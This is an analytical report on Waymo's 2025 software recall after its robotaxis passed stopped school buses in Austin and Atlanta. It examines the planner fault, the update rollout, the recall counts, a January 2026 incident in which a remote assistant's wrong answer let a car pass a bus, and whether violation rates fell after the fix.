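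The fault might still explain a few of these cases. A car can be "stopping" when it has barely begun to brake, and in Waymo's first known case the car slowed to 5 mph but apparently did not come to a halt. If the planner canceled the braking sooner, for example at 25 mph, the car might appear on a bus camera not to have slowed at all. Koopman did not list the videos he meant or say how many there were, and sorting them properly would require the cars' own speed records. But the fault cannot explain any case in which a car kept its speed all the way past the bus, because that car was not yielding.

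The fault could explain why some of the Austin cars set off again, but not why they braked only after passing a bus's first stop arm, which was already a violation. WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) described a similar video from December, after the update, in which the car stopped briefly only after committing the violation. Late recognition of the bus or its signals seems a more likely reason for the late braking.

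Koopman also objected that the cars that stopped and then drove on generally weren't repositioning themselves to avoid blocking the bus. This objection is stronger for a car that had stopped behind the bus, which could hardly block it, than for an oncoming car, which can clear the road in front of the bus by driving past it. For a car behind the bus, the fault would require some other priority vehicle, and KXAN did not report seeing one.

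His last objection was that the car never had a reason to move, since a school bus doesn't move until its driver closes the door and turns off the signals. This seems right as a criticism of the design, but it doesn't count against Waymo's explanation, because Waymo also says the car should have stayed where it was.

Waymo's public statements allowed for other causes more than the recall form did. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that the software issue had "contributed to" the incidents. When it announced the recall, it said the recall related to "appropriately slowing and stopping", as quoted in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025). The form describes cars that had slowed or stopped and then left too early. If Waymo's cars also had trouble slowing down in time, the company has not described that fault publicly.

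### Trouble recognizing the signals

Waymo's claim that the bus's signals were hidden from the car in Atlanta is hard to reconcile with the fault on the recall form, because a car that has not detected the signals is not waiting for them to turn off.

The fault may still have contributed to the Atlanta incident. NHTSA noted that the car stopped at first, and it could plausibly have been in the way near the front of the bus. The incident also happened after Waymo had broadly deployed the August release. Waymo did not say on the recall form whether it attributed the incident to the fault.

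Later events suggest that Waymo's cars had difficulty recognizing the signals. Austin ISD's transport head told Ekbatani that in early December Waymo tested two cars for four hours in a district parking lot, around seven school buses from different manufacturers. In a statement that Koopman quoted, Waymo said it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". Such data would be most useful to Waymo if it wasn't sure its cars could read every bus correctly. In the January 2026 incident, the car stopped and then sent a remote worker a question about whether a school bus with active signals was in view.

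All of this happened after the update, so it is only indirect evidence about the earlier violations. Waymo may also have been looking for weaknesses that had not yet caused any violations.

Koopman speculated that a deeper cause might be a move by Waymo to end-to-end machine learning. In this approach, a single trained system turns sensor data into driving decisions, replacing separately built parts for detection, prediction and planning. He expects such systems to handle normal driving better but to be hard to correct in rare situations, and he thought Waymo's extra data collection might be a sign of this.

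Waymo has not confirmed any such change in connection with the recall. Its recall form describes a prediction method whose results feed into a rule about priority vehicles. That sounds more like separate parts than one trained system, though some of the parts may be trained. Koopman based his suggestion partly on the problem having appeared suddenly within a few months. The Atlanta violation in May makes that less likely.

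### How many incidents the fault can explain

School districts in Austin and Atlanta recorded a combined 25 violations by mid-November 2025. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault but did not say which cities they came from. It therefore gave no cause on the recall form for at least 13 of the 25 violations.

The fault may have caused more than 12 violations. Waymo counted only citations, and its first known case did not lead to one. Some notices may also have reached the company too late for the count, or without enough detail to match them to a car's records. But nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can check whether the company correctly attributed the 12 to the fault.

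The fault most convincingly explains violations by cars that stopped for a bus between mid-September and mid-November and then left early, as on South First Street. Cars that never slowed need a different explanation, and so does the Atlanta violation in May, unless Waymo is mistaken about when the behavior began. If Waymo had updated every car by November 17, as it says, the old software cannot have caused violations after that date. Whatever caused the May violation may have remained after the update, unless one of the other school bus changes in the same release fixed it.

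## What the update changed and how many vehicles it covered

The update reversed one priority in the car's planner. While a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, the planner now prioritizes staying stopped for the bus over moving out of another vehicle's way. If the bus driver turns off the lights before the stop arm folds back, the car should stay stopped until the arm is in.

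Waymo did not report removing the features for priority vehicles or going back to its older prediction method, so it probably kept both. A car stopped in front of a school bus may still calculate that it is blocking the bus, but that should no longer make it move. The repair is sensible because it doesn't depend on better predictions. It also delays other traffic very little, since a school bus should not leave with its signals on, and a city bus stuck behind the Waymo car has to wait for the school bus anyway. The new ranking still helps only if the ADS detects the signals.

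On the recall form NHTSA posted, Waymo described the new behavior as a fixed rule and gave no figure for how often its cars might still pass a stopped school bus. Waymo was more cautious about its May 2025 recall over collisions with gates and chains, writing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) only that its new software had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of hitting them.

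### Other school bus changes in the same release

Waymo noted twice on the school bus form that the release contained other "enhancements" to how its cars behave around school buses, but didn't describe them. They may be the further improvements it promised in October. Some may concern how the cars initially slow down for a bus, which wasn't part of the defect on the form.

Waymo has since disclosed more about side changes. When it recalled its cars in June 2026 for driving into freeway construction zones, it listed several in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). For example, the cars would respond better to emergency vehicles when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, and remote assistance would be able to do more if a car got into one.

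The missing description makes the recall harder to judge. If Waymo's cars passed fewer stopped school buses after the update, the improvement could have come from the new ranking or from one of the unnamed changes. If they kept passing buses, nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA could easily tell whether the company had already tried to fix the cause.

### A rollout in stages

Waymo normally sends out new driving software on a regular schedule, but it released the school bus change early as a hotfix. The first cars received it on November 5, 2025, six days after the Field Safety Committee's decision, and all of them had it by November 17. Waymo wrote that it had validated the hotfix before releasing it but did not explain how.

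Waymo installed the release on part of the fleet at a time. Software companies commonly do this so that a mistake in a new release reaches only some users before anyone notices it. The precaution makes sense for Waymo in particular because a routine release had caused this fault. But the last cars to be updated kept the old software for up to 18 days after the committee had decided to replace it.

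Twelve days was fairly quick for Waymo. The August release that exposed the fault took roughly four weeks to reach broad deployment, and the software for gates and chains took seven weeks to reach a much smaller fleet in late 2024. Waymo moved faster after one of its cars hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley in May 2024. It updated the software in all 672 affected cars between May 29 and June 3, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). Corrected maps reached the last of them three days later.

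### Why the recall came after the repair

Waymo can update its software without filing a recall, and its Safety Board did not decide to file this one until every car had the new release.

Waymo had also updated its software before filing an earlier recall. In December 2023, two of its cars hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an angle. Waymo began installing a fix on December 20 and finished on January 12. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo discussed the collisions with the agency five times, the last on February 7, the day its Safety Board decided to file. Waymo said it filed to meet its "notification obligations", and it gave similar reasons for the pole and gate recalls. The company apparently regards a recall as a required report to the government about software it has already replaced.

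It makes sense for Waymo to release a working repair before the paperwork is ready. But the public then gets its first official account of the fault only after the faulty software is gone, and a company that has finished the repair has less reason to file the report quickly.

Waymo owned all of the affected cars, so it had nobody to notify, and NHTSA's standard paperwork fits this arrangement badly. NHTSA wrote in its letter acknowledging the gate recall, *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025), that Waymo had updated the software "free of charge", although Waymo was the only possible customer. NHTSA also required eight quarterly progress reports, starting after the quarter in which Waymo notifies its purchasers.

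That letter also includes a reminder that once a manufacturer has told NHTSA about a safety defect, it may not sell the defective product or introduce it into interstate commerce until it has applied the remedy. This would arguably bar Waymo from adding new cars that ran the old software.

Owning the fleet is an advantage for safety because Waymo could update every car itself, while an ordinary car owner can ignore a recall letter for years. Waymo knew from its own records which cars it had updated, and the public has to rely on those same records.

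### Reports that the recall took cars off the road

The recall took no vehicles out of service. According to NHTSA, Waymo had repaired every affected vehicle by November 17 (Khanna, 2025, *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says*).

Some publications misreported the recall. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) told its readers, who include school security staff, that the recall had "ultimately removed 3,067 robotaxis from the road". A school official who believed this might have thought that Waymo had given Austin ISD roughly what it asked for. The summary line above Government Technology's story suggested that a software update of November 17 might have caused the illegal passes, but that was the date Waymo finished installing the repair.

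The recall form may have contributed to the first mistake, because it has the words "Do Not Drive" and "Park Outside" beside "Consumer Advisories". The same words appear on Waymo's 2026 forms for other faults, so they are probably labels for two tick boxes rather than advice about these cars.

### What the figure of 3,067 counts

Waymo recalled 3,067 automated driving systems, one per vehicle. NHTSA and the NTSB both describe the recall as covering 3,067 vehicles.

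The recall covered fifth-generation systems that had run the affected software and were in cars capable of driving without a human inside. Waymo left out fifth-generation systems in cars that could not operate driverless, presumably because a person at the wheel could have stopped the car from setting off. The recall also excluded Waymo's newer sixth-generation system, which first appears in the company's recalls in May 2026.

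The affected software runs from the August 20, 2025 release up to, but not including, the November 5 release. The form lists these as "production dates", but they refer to the software, and many of the cars were older.

This recall covers an 11-week range, while the range in Waymo's five other recalls between February 2024 and June 2026 goes back to March 17, 2022. So the company was treating those other faults as weaknesses that had been there all along, whereas here it reported a fault that it had introduced with an update. If the same fault also caused some of the violations from before that update, the recall should have covered older software as well. That would make little practical difference, because Waymo has replaced the older software too.

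Waymo reported that 100% of the recalled systems had the defect, as one would expect of identical copies of a software release. In a recall of a mechanical part, a manufacturer might estimate that only a few percent of the units have a defect such as a bad weld. A shared software defect led two Waymo cars to hit the same towed pickup minutes apart in 2023, because both misjudged its movement in the same way.

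The 100% means that every one of the 3,067 cars could have driven past a stopped school bus under certain circumstances. Many may never have met those circumstances during the weeks when they ran the affected software.

### Two other counts, 2,000 and 2,895

When NHTSA opened its investigation on October 17, 2025, it estimated that there were 2,000 fifth-generation systems but did not explain how it reached that figure. Seven weeks later, Waymo reported about 3,000.

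No source explains why Waymo's count was more than a thousand vehicles higher than NHTSA's. Waymo was adding cars at the time, and its count would include any that joined the fleet between October 17 and November 5, but it seems unlikely to have added that many in under three weeks. More likely, NHTSA's round number was already out of date. Waymo's count is the better figure for the size of the recall because it came from records of each car.

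NHTSA later used that figure in an investigation that did not involve a school bus. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the street near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries. The agency's opening document for the investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), estimates the number of fifth-generation systems at 3,067. The recall count covered a slightly different group, because it left out cars that could not drive themselves without a person inside.

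The recall query of November 2026 covers 2,895 vehicles, 172 fewer than the recall, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This difference is also unexplained. My guess is that NHTSA counted only the recalled cars that Waymo still had a year later, since some would have been wrecked or retired by then. The figure is unlikely to be the whole fifth-generation fleet, because Waymo's June recall listed 3,871 cars with that system.

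St-Pierre (2026) wrote in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, an article for a Quebec car site, that the query covered nearly three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns. That is correct if the fleet was about the size of the June recall. The share is closer to 65% when measured against the 4,488 cars Waymo recalled later in November.

### Waymo's other recalls

Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counted the June 2026 recall as the company's sixth. Waymo filed two more on November 19, 2026, over closed freeway lanes and over intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The table uses the dates on Waymo's filings with NHTSA. Details of the two November recalls come from Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important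 Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

| Date filed | Fault | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 16, 2024 | Wrongly predicting the path of a vehicle towed at an angle | 444 | Software, finished January 12, 2024 |
| June 10, 2024 | Hitting poles within the roadway | 672 | Software and maps, finished June 6, 2024 |
| May 12, 2025 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | Software, finished December 26, 2024 |
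| December 10, 2025 | Leaving a stopped school bus too early | 3,067 | Software, finished November 17, 2025 |
| May 6, 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded, higher-speed roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive, from April 20, 2026; final remedy still in development at filing |
| June 17, 2026 | Driving at speed in freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Freeway driving restricted; software finished June 29, 2026 |
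| November 19, 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Cars kept off freeways; final remedy still in development |
| November 19, 2026 | Responding wrongly to manual traffic control | 4,488 | Software, finished November 6, 2026 |

The number of vehicles per recall rose about tenfold in under three years, mostly because Waymo's fleet grew. Each recall covers nearly every driverless car Waymo has, so the number is a poor measure of how serious the faults were.

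Two of the later faults resemble the one at school buses. In the June 2026 case, Waymo found that its cars had driven between cones into closed lanes partly because the ADS gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. As with the school buses, the planner's ranking of two reasonable aims was wrong, and Waymo's remedy changed it. The manual traffic control recall followed a collision. Claims Journal reported that the Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked the officer from view. Rivers described the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. In both this case and the school bus case, the car had correctly stopped but apparently did not treat the instruction to stop as remaining in force until someone lifted it.

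The recalls also differ in what Waymo did before it had a finished repair. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove into it at reduced speed. The same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places where this might happen again. It also restricted freeway driving that spring after its cars entered construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area.

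The November freeway recall is a less clear example of Waymo's own caution. Its cars entered closed lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6, Rivers reported from the recall documents. On November 6 Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars drove into lanes coned off for construction. Waymo stopped freeway trips in the rest of the country only after California barred it from the state's freeways. According to the recall documents, it is keeping its cars off freeways until it has a remedy. Waymo says none of these events caused a collision or injury.

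Waymo listed no restriction of this kind on the recall form for the school bus fault, and its cars kept driving at school bus hours while it prepared and installed the hotfix. School buses are harder to avoid than freeways, and a restriction imposed on October 30, when the software change was ready, would have lasted less than three weeks. But by the following spring, Waymo had shown that it could limit its cars by time and place within a day when it judged the risk high enough.

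## The January 2026 incident and the role of remote assistance

On January 12, 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished installing its update, one of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote worker a question about it. The worker gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus's stop arms. The recall had addressed cars that left too early because of a priority in their own software, but this car's decision involved a person.

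### What happened on East Oltorf Street

On March 3, the NTSB published a preliminary account of the encounter based on video. At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound Austin ISD bus had stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the speed limit was 35 mph.

The Waymo car, an empty 2024 Jaguar I-Pace, was heading east in the left through-lane. A turn lane and the left westbound lane separated it from the bus. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the left westbound lane.

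While stopped, the Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus in the eastbound lane to the right of the Waymo car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus during that stop, and there was no crash.

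The car behind may have been waiting only because the Waymo car was in its way. If so, the agent's answer released two vehicles.

*NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that the passing cars prompted the question. That is plausible, since drivers who don't stop are some evidence that a bus isn't loading, but the NTSB gave only the order of events and did not say why the car sent the question. The first three cars could have briefly blocked the view of the bus because they drove between it and the Waymo car, but the fourth could not have, since it passed on the other side of the Waymo car.

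### How a Waymo car asks for help

On February 3, Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven self-driving vehicle companies to ask about their remote staff. Waymo replied two weeks later with a letter explaining its remote assistance, signed by its head of operations, Ryan McNamara (McNamara, 2026).

The ADS starts each exchange by sending a request when it encounters an ambiguous situation and could benefit from more context, "even if the ADS can confidently proceed". The request goes to an available agent certified for that type of question, who answers and returns to a pool to wait for another car's request. Agents don't watch cars continuously, so the agent in Novi probably knew little about the encounter beyond what was on the screen.

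Agents can connect to the car and check its cameras and sensors, according to Phoenix station ABC15. The NTSB has not said what this agent saw, or for how long. A still image could have been taken at a moment when the strobing lights were dark, but it should still have shown the stop arms if they were in view.

Remote agents usually answer the ADS's requests within seconds. Waymo says the ADS resolves the vast majority of these requests before an agent replies. In Austin, the car apparently waited for the agent's answer.

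Agents handle requests as different as checking whether a car is clean and suggesting a path around an obstacle. In Austin, the agent only had to supply a fact, but that fact determined whether the car could legally move.

About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 cars in the fleet of about 3,000 that Waymo had when it wrote the letter. They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. The most experienced agents form the Event Response Team, which works only in the US and handles collisions and contact with the police. According to the NTSB, after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb. The NTSB has not said whether the agent who answered the school bus question belonged to the Event Response Team.

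The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only this team could move a stopped vehicle. That claim refers to a tool that prompts a stranded car to move at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road. Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training. But an ordinary answer from a remote assistant can also get a stopped car moving if the ADS is waiting for that answer, as happened in Austin.

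Waymo says that the car stays in control throughout. *Advice, not control* (2026), a public account the company posted on the day of the letter, describes an agent's answer as advice that the ADS "can decide to use or reject".

### Why the update did not prevent it

The update makes the car prioritize waiting for a school bus over clearing the way, but only while the ADS treats the vehicle ahead as a school bus with active signals. The agent's "No" ruled that out and so removed the car's reason to wait. The NTSB did not report that the car was clearing the way for anyone. The update could have worked as Waymo designed it without keeping the car stopped.

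According to Reuters, NHTSA's recall query concerns cars that pass a bus after initially slowing or stopping. Both this violation and the recalled fault fit that description, and bus video alone would not distinguish between them.

It is less clear how well the ADS had recognized the bus. The car had stopped correctly, and Waymo says its cars sometimes ask for help even when they could confidently proceed, so the request alone doesn't prove that the ADS was unsure. But the ADS then acted on an answer that the strobing lights and stop arms contradicted. Either its sensors had not clearly registered those signals, or its software gave the agent's answer more weight than its own observations. The two faults would need different repairs, and the NTSB has not said which one occurred.

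Waymo also hasn't said whether its cars sent this question before November, or whether sending it was one of the unspecified school bus changes in the update.

### Why the car did not reject the answer

Waymo told Markey that the ADS is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions and that the company checks this in every software release. It gave the example of a car that delayed taking an agent's suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

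That safeguard works well against collisions because the car can compare the suggested path with what its sensors detect, but it is much weaker against a wrong answer about the law or a signal. On East Oltorf Street, the lane ahead was presumably clear, so a check for obstacles would have found no reason to stop. The danger was that a child might step out later, and the answer the car had just received removed the reason to allow for that.

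Waymo (2025) had written two months earlier that its cars do not rely solely on an agent's input, in an announcement of the results of an audit by TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company. The auditors spent several days at a remote assistance site and confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed an industry guide to remote assistance. This is decent evidence that Waymo trains its agents properly, but Waymo did not report that the auditors had measured how often agents answer correctly.

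The wording of the question may also have contributed. It asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that the agent mistook the bus for another vehicle, or recognized it but thought its signals were off. The published exchange doesn't show which mistake the agent made. Asking the two questions separately would at least have made the error easier to trace.

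The remote agent's wrong "no" sent the car past a bus that was picking up children, when a wrong "yes" would only have made it wait briefly. Waymo could reasonably require more evidence for a "no" than for a "yes", for example by asking another agent or keeping the car stopped whenever its own sensors detect a stop arm. Waymo has not said whether it does either.

### Markey's criticism

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, used the Austin incident to challenge their assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. It asked whether the agent had a US driver's license, whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, and why the car followed the advice anyway.

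The first two explanations are unlikely. The agent in this case was in Michigan, and Waymo requires all its agents to hold a driver's license, so the agent probably had a US license, though neither Waymo nor the NTSB has confirmed this. Markey had been particularly concerned about agents abroad. At a Senate hearing on February 4, Waymo's Mauricio Peña confirmed that some agents work in the Philippines. Markey called this "completely unacceptable", according to the newsletter Changing Lanes. Agents there hold Philippine licenses.

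Waymo reports a median one-way connection delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centers, which would not normally make an active signal look inactive. The stop arms were still out when the car passed them, after the agent had answered. A much longer delay could have mattered if the agent saw images from before the bus turned on its signals, but nothing the NTSB has published suggests there was one.

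Markey's third question matters most. It applies equally to agents in Michigan and Manila, and a faster connection would not resolve it.

### How Waymo handles agents' mistakes

Waymo tests applicants for color blindness and spatial recognition. Agents practice on recordings of real events and must pass a test for each type of request before they answer live ones. They retake the tests every six months. Waymo measures their performance by correctness and handling time. Measuring handling time might encourage hasty answers, although the letter doesn't say how much weight Waymo gives it.

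An agent who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and must retrain before returning to live work. If Waymo followed this policy in January, the agent in Novi stopped live work once the company discovered the error, but another agent who received the same question could still make the same mistake.

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, described a broader approach in its own reply to Markey, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). The company said it investigates how a remote worker's error happened and may change its tools or procedures as a result. Waymo may do this too, but its letter mentions only reviews of sampled events, coaching and retraining.

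None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often their vehicles receive remote help. Waymo called its figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the ADS performs, partly because the ADS resolves most of them itself. That is a fair point about requests in general, but for school buses the useful figures would be how many questions agents answer and how many they get wrong. If excellent agents answered a hypothetical 500 such questions a week and got only 1% wrong, they would still give five cars a week bad advice about a school bus.

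Markey had also asked for details of any crash, near miss or similar event in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo declined to answer, again citing business confidentiality. The NTSB also restricts what parties to an investigation may release, which may be another reason Waymo did not discuss the January incident. The public first learned of the agent's answer from the NTSB, two weeks after Waymo's letter.

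When announcing the report, Senator Edward J. Markey's office said he would introduce legislation on where remote agents may work, their qualifications, connection delays and reporting. The reporting rules seem most relevant to this incident, if they require companies to disclose remote agents' wrong answers.

### Whether the agent was driving

Waymo says its agents give advice and do not drive. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman disputes how much that distinction proves, arguing that a person who tells a car the color of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, even if the car remains "in charge". He writes that this kind of help was involved in an earlier Waymo mishap.

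His argument fits the Austin case closely. Recognizing a stop signal is part of monitoring the road, which a Level 4 system is supposed to do by itself. The agent never steered or braked, but supplied the fact on which the decision to go depended. Waymo's best reply is that the ADS could have ignored the agent and remained stopped. This is true of the design Waymo describes, but it also means the company can't blame the failure entirely on human error, because its software accepted the agent's answer.

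### The NTSB investigation

The NTSB announced its investigation, HWY26FH007, in January 2026. The agency would examine how Waymo's cars interact with school buses that are loading and unloading students, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Peña said Waymo saw the investigation as an opportunity to give the agency "transparent insights" into its approach to safety. When the preliminary report came out, the company told Shepardson that it appreciated the NTSB's work, but did not explain the wrong answer.

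Austin ISD and Waymo, the two parties to the investigation, supply facts and technical knowledge, while the agency does its own analysis. This arrangement is useful because the district has the bus video and Waymo has the records of what the ADS detected and what the remote assistance agent saw.

The investigation also covers the other Austin incidents, including one on January 14, two days after remote assistance's wrong answer. A Waymo car passed a 2023 International school bus on a special-needs route. Children on such routes may need more time or help to board, so a car that leaves early could put them at particular risk. The NTSB has given no further details, including whether the car stopped first or contacted remote assistance, so the incident can't yet count as a second case of bad advice.

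The NTSB later added a March 25 incident in which a Waymo car passed an Austin ISD bus that had stopped for students, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Waymo said it would keep working with the district and the NTSB. Talk1370's article did not mention remote assistance.

NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the Austin case as ongoing. The agency has not published a probable cause or findings on the agent's answer since its preliminary report, but it intends to issue safety recommendations. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would appear in early 2027 at the earliest.

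Waymo has not announced any change to how its cars send agents questions about school buses, how agents answer, or what the ADS does when an answer conflicts with its sensor data. It may have made such changes privately, and NHTSA could ask about them in the recall query. Without that information, the public cannot tell whether another wrong "No" from an agent would have the same result.

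## Whether the update stopped the violations

Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses in Austin after every car had the November software update. The known cases since then are from December 2025 and from January and March 2026. It is harder to say how much the update helped, because the numbers are small and the published counts cover different things.

### The violations that test the finished update

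All five violations that Austin ISD cited in its November 20 letter happened while Waymo was rolling out the update, so they can't show whether the finished update worked. Violations were more frequent in that period than earlier in the school year, when the district counted 12 in the first ten weeks, through late October. It then recorded these five within about eight school days.

CBT News reported a violation on December 1, which is a proper test of the update because the rollout had already ended. If the district closed for all of Thanksgiving week, as Texas schools commonly do, that was only the fifth school day after the rollout. WSMV described a December bus video in which the car stopped only after committing the violation. The video may show the same event.

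The NTSB lists two more incidents, on January 12 and 14, 2026. The first is the one in which a remote worker gave the car a wrong answer. Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*, a summary of an article in The Verge, mentions one on January 19, when a car passed a bus with its stop arm out as children waited to cross. That date is doubtful because January 19 was Martin Luther King Jr. Day, a federal holiday on which school buses don't normally run. The summary may describe an incident already on the list. The latest violation with a public date was on March 25, and the NTSB later added it to its investigation.

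Austin ISD had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to Ekbatani, up from 19 by November 14. The December 1 and January 12 violations are two of the five new ones, and one on January 14 may be a third. The others have no public date. The district has sometimes learned of violations well after they happened, so one or two of these could date from before November 17.

### How far the rate fell

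Austin recorded 19 violations from August 19 to November 14, or 1.5 a week over about twelve and a half weeks. It recorded five from November 18 to mid-January. That period covers eight calendar weeks but only about five and a half school weeks, assuming a week off at Thanksgiving and two over the winter holidays. The rate was therefore about 0.9 per school week, roughly 40% lower.

A drop of that size could easily be luck. If the cars had been equally likely to pass a stopped bus before and after the update, the 24 violations would still have shown a drop at least this large about one time in five. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of more than 80% to a rise of about two-thirds. But if two of the five violations counted after the update were older ones that the district found late, the fall would be about two-thirds, and luck would be a much weaker explanation.

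The improvement looks far larger compared with early November, when the cameras caught five violations in eight school days. That comparison overstates the update's effect, because an unusually bad stretch is usually followed by a more ordinary one even without a fix.

Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault it repaired. Even if all 12 came from Austin, that fault would not explain at least seven of the city's 19 violations, or a little over one every two weeks. At that rate, a repair that eliminated the fault and changed nothing else would have left about three violations in the next five and a half school weeks, when Austin recorded between two and five.

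The Austin numbers are consistent with a repair that fixed the fault Waymo named but left other causes in place. They are also consistent with a repair that only partly worked, and there are too few cases to tell the two apart from the weekly rate. To tell which happened, someone would have to investigate why the car moved in each later violation, which NHTSA now intends to do.

The weekly counts also aren't adjusted for the number of cars on the road. Judging by the size of Waymo's recalls, its fleet grew by 46% between December 2025 and November 2026. In Austin, where Koopman counted about 200 Waymo cars in January, the company had also just expanded its service area. More cars on more streets encounter more school buses, so violations per car probably fell by more than the weekly totals suggest. But over two months, the effect would have been small unless the Austin fleet grew much faster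 than the national one.

Atlanta's counts show no sign of improvement. Its schools recorded six violations between May and November 11, and Blad's article for Education Week (2026) put the total at nine by late January. School was in session for roughly four months of the first period and two of the second, so the pace hardly changed. However, the three later incidents are very little evidence, and some may have happened before November 17.

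### What each published count covers

News reports have given at least six different totals for these violations, often without an end date. Most of the differences arise because the counts ended on different dates.

| Count | Counted by | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 violations | Austin ISD | Start of the school year to late October 2025 | The district's letter of October 29 |
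| 12 citations | Waymo | Citations it tied to the recalled fault, September 25 to November 14, 2025; cities not named | NHTSA |
| 19 violations | Austin ISD | August 19 to November 14, 2025 | Austin ISD |
| 20 violations | Austin ISD | First week of classes to early December 2025 | FOX 7 Austin |
| 23 violations | Austin ISD | Incidents documented before the NTSB opened its investigation on January 23, 2026 | Education Week |
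| 24 violations | Austin ISD | Start of the school year to mid-January 2026 | Ekbatani |
| 6 violations | Atlanta Public Schools | May to November 11, 2025 | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| 9 violations | Atlanta Public Schools | May 2025 to late January 2026 | Education Week |
| 8 citations | NHTSA | Citations from Austin ISD; period not stated | Bot Mutiny |

The two counts of 12 match by coincidence. Austin ISD's count starts in August, while Waymo's starts in late September and runs past the date of the district's letter.

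The later count, 23, is lower than the 24 that the district had confirmed more than a week before the NTSB opened its investigation. The lower figure may have been out of date, or the district may have withdrawn a case after reviewing the video.

According to Slashdot's summary, at least four violations followed the software update, which seems to conflict with the five implied by Austin's totals. The two counts agree if The Verge started counting from the recall in early December, when the total was 20.

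NHTSA's count of eight citations is harder to interpret. It is far below Austin's total, so it probably covers only part of the period or only the citations that reached the agency by a certain route. It could plausibly be Austin's total since the update, given up to five by mid-January and at least one in March, but nothing published confirms this.

When NHTSA announced its recall query in November 2026, a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal reported 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Both counts stop before the rollout ended, but readers who also see the news that violations had continued could mistake them for counts of violations after the repair.

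### The data collection in December

Austin ISD supplied the parking lot and all seven school buses for Waymo's four-hour test of two cars in early December. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transport, told Ekbatani that his staff did everything Waymo asked.

The Texas Tribune (2026) reported from an interview with Travis Pickford of the district's police that Waymo was apparently trying to make its cars better at recognizing buses. Waymo's Mauricio Peña similarly told the Senate on February 4 that the company was working with the district to collect data on "different lighting patterns and different conditions", according to Medill on the Hill (2026), a student news service. A system that mistakes red lights for amber will treat a loading bus as one that is still slowing down.

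A session like this can help if the cars misread certain lights, but it does less for other problems. Seven buses are a small sample of the district's 519, and a parking lot lacks most of what makes these encounters difficult, such as passing cars that block the view or children waiting at the curb. It also wouldn't help if the software detects the bus correctly but the car pulls away anyway because of a planning error.

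"The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations", Hafezizadeh said. Those violations are weak evidence that collecting the data didn't help, because no car could benefit until Waymo had added the data to its training, tested the result and sent out new software. Waymo has not said when it did so, and Peña was still describing the work as under way in February.

Pickford complained to The Texas Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning". Unlike a human driver, who can change habits overnight after a ticket, a Waymo car behaves the same way until the company changes its software. The district had been sending its citations to the company, and according to Pickford, Waymo paid each one on time, so it knew about the violations.

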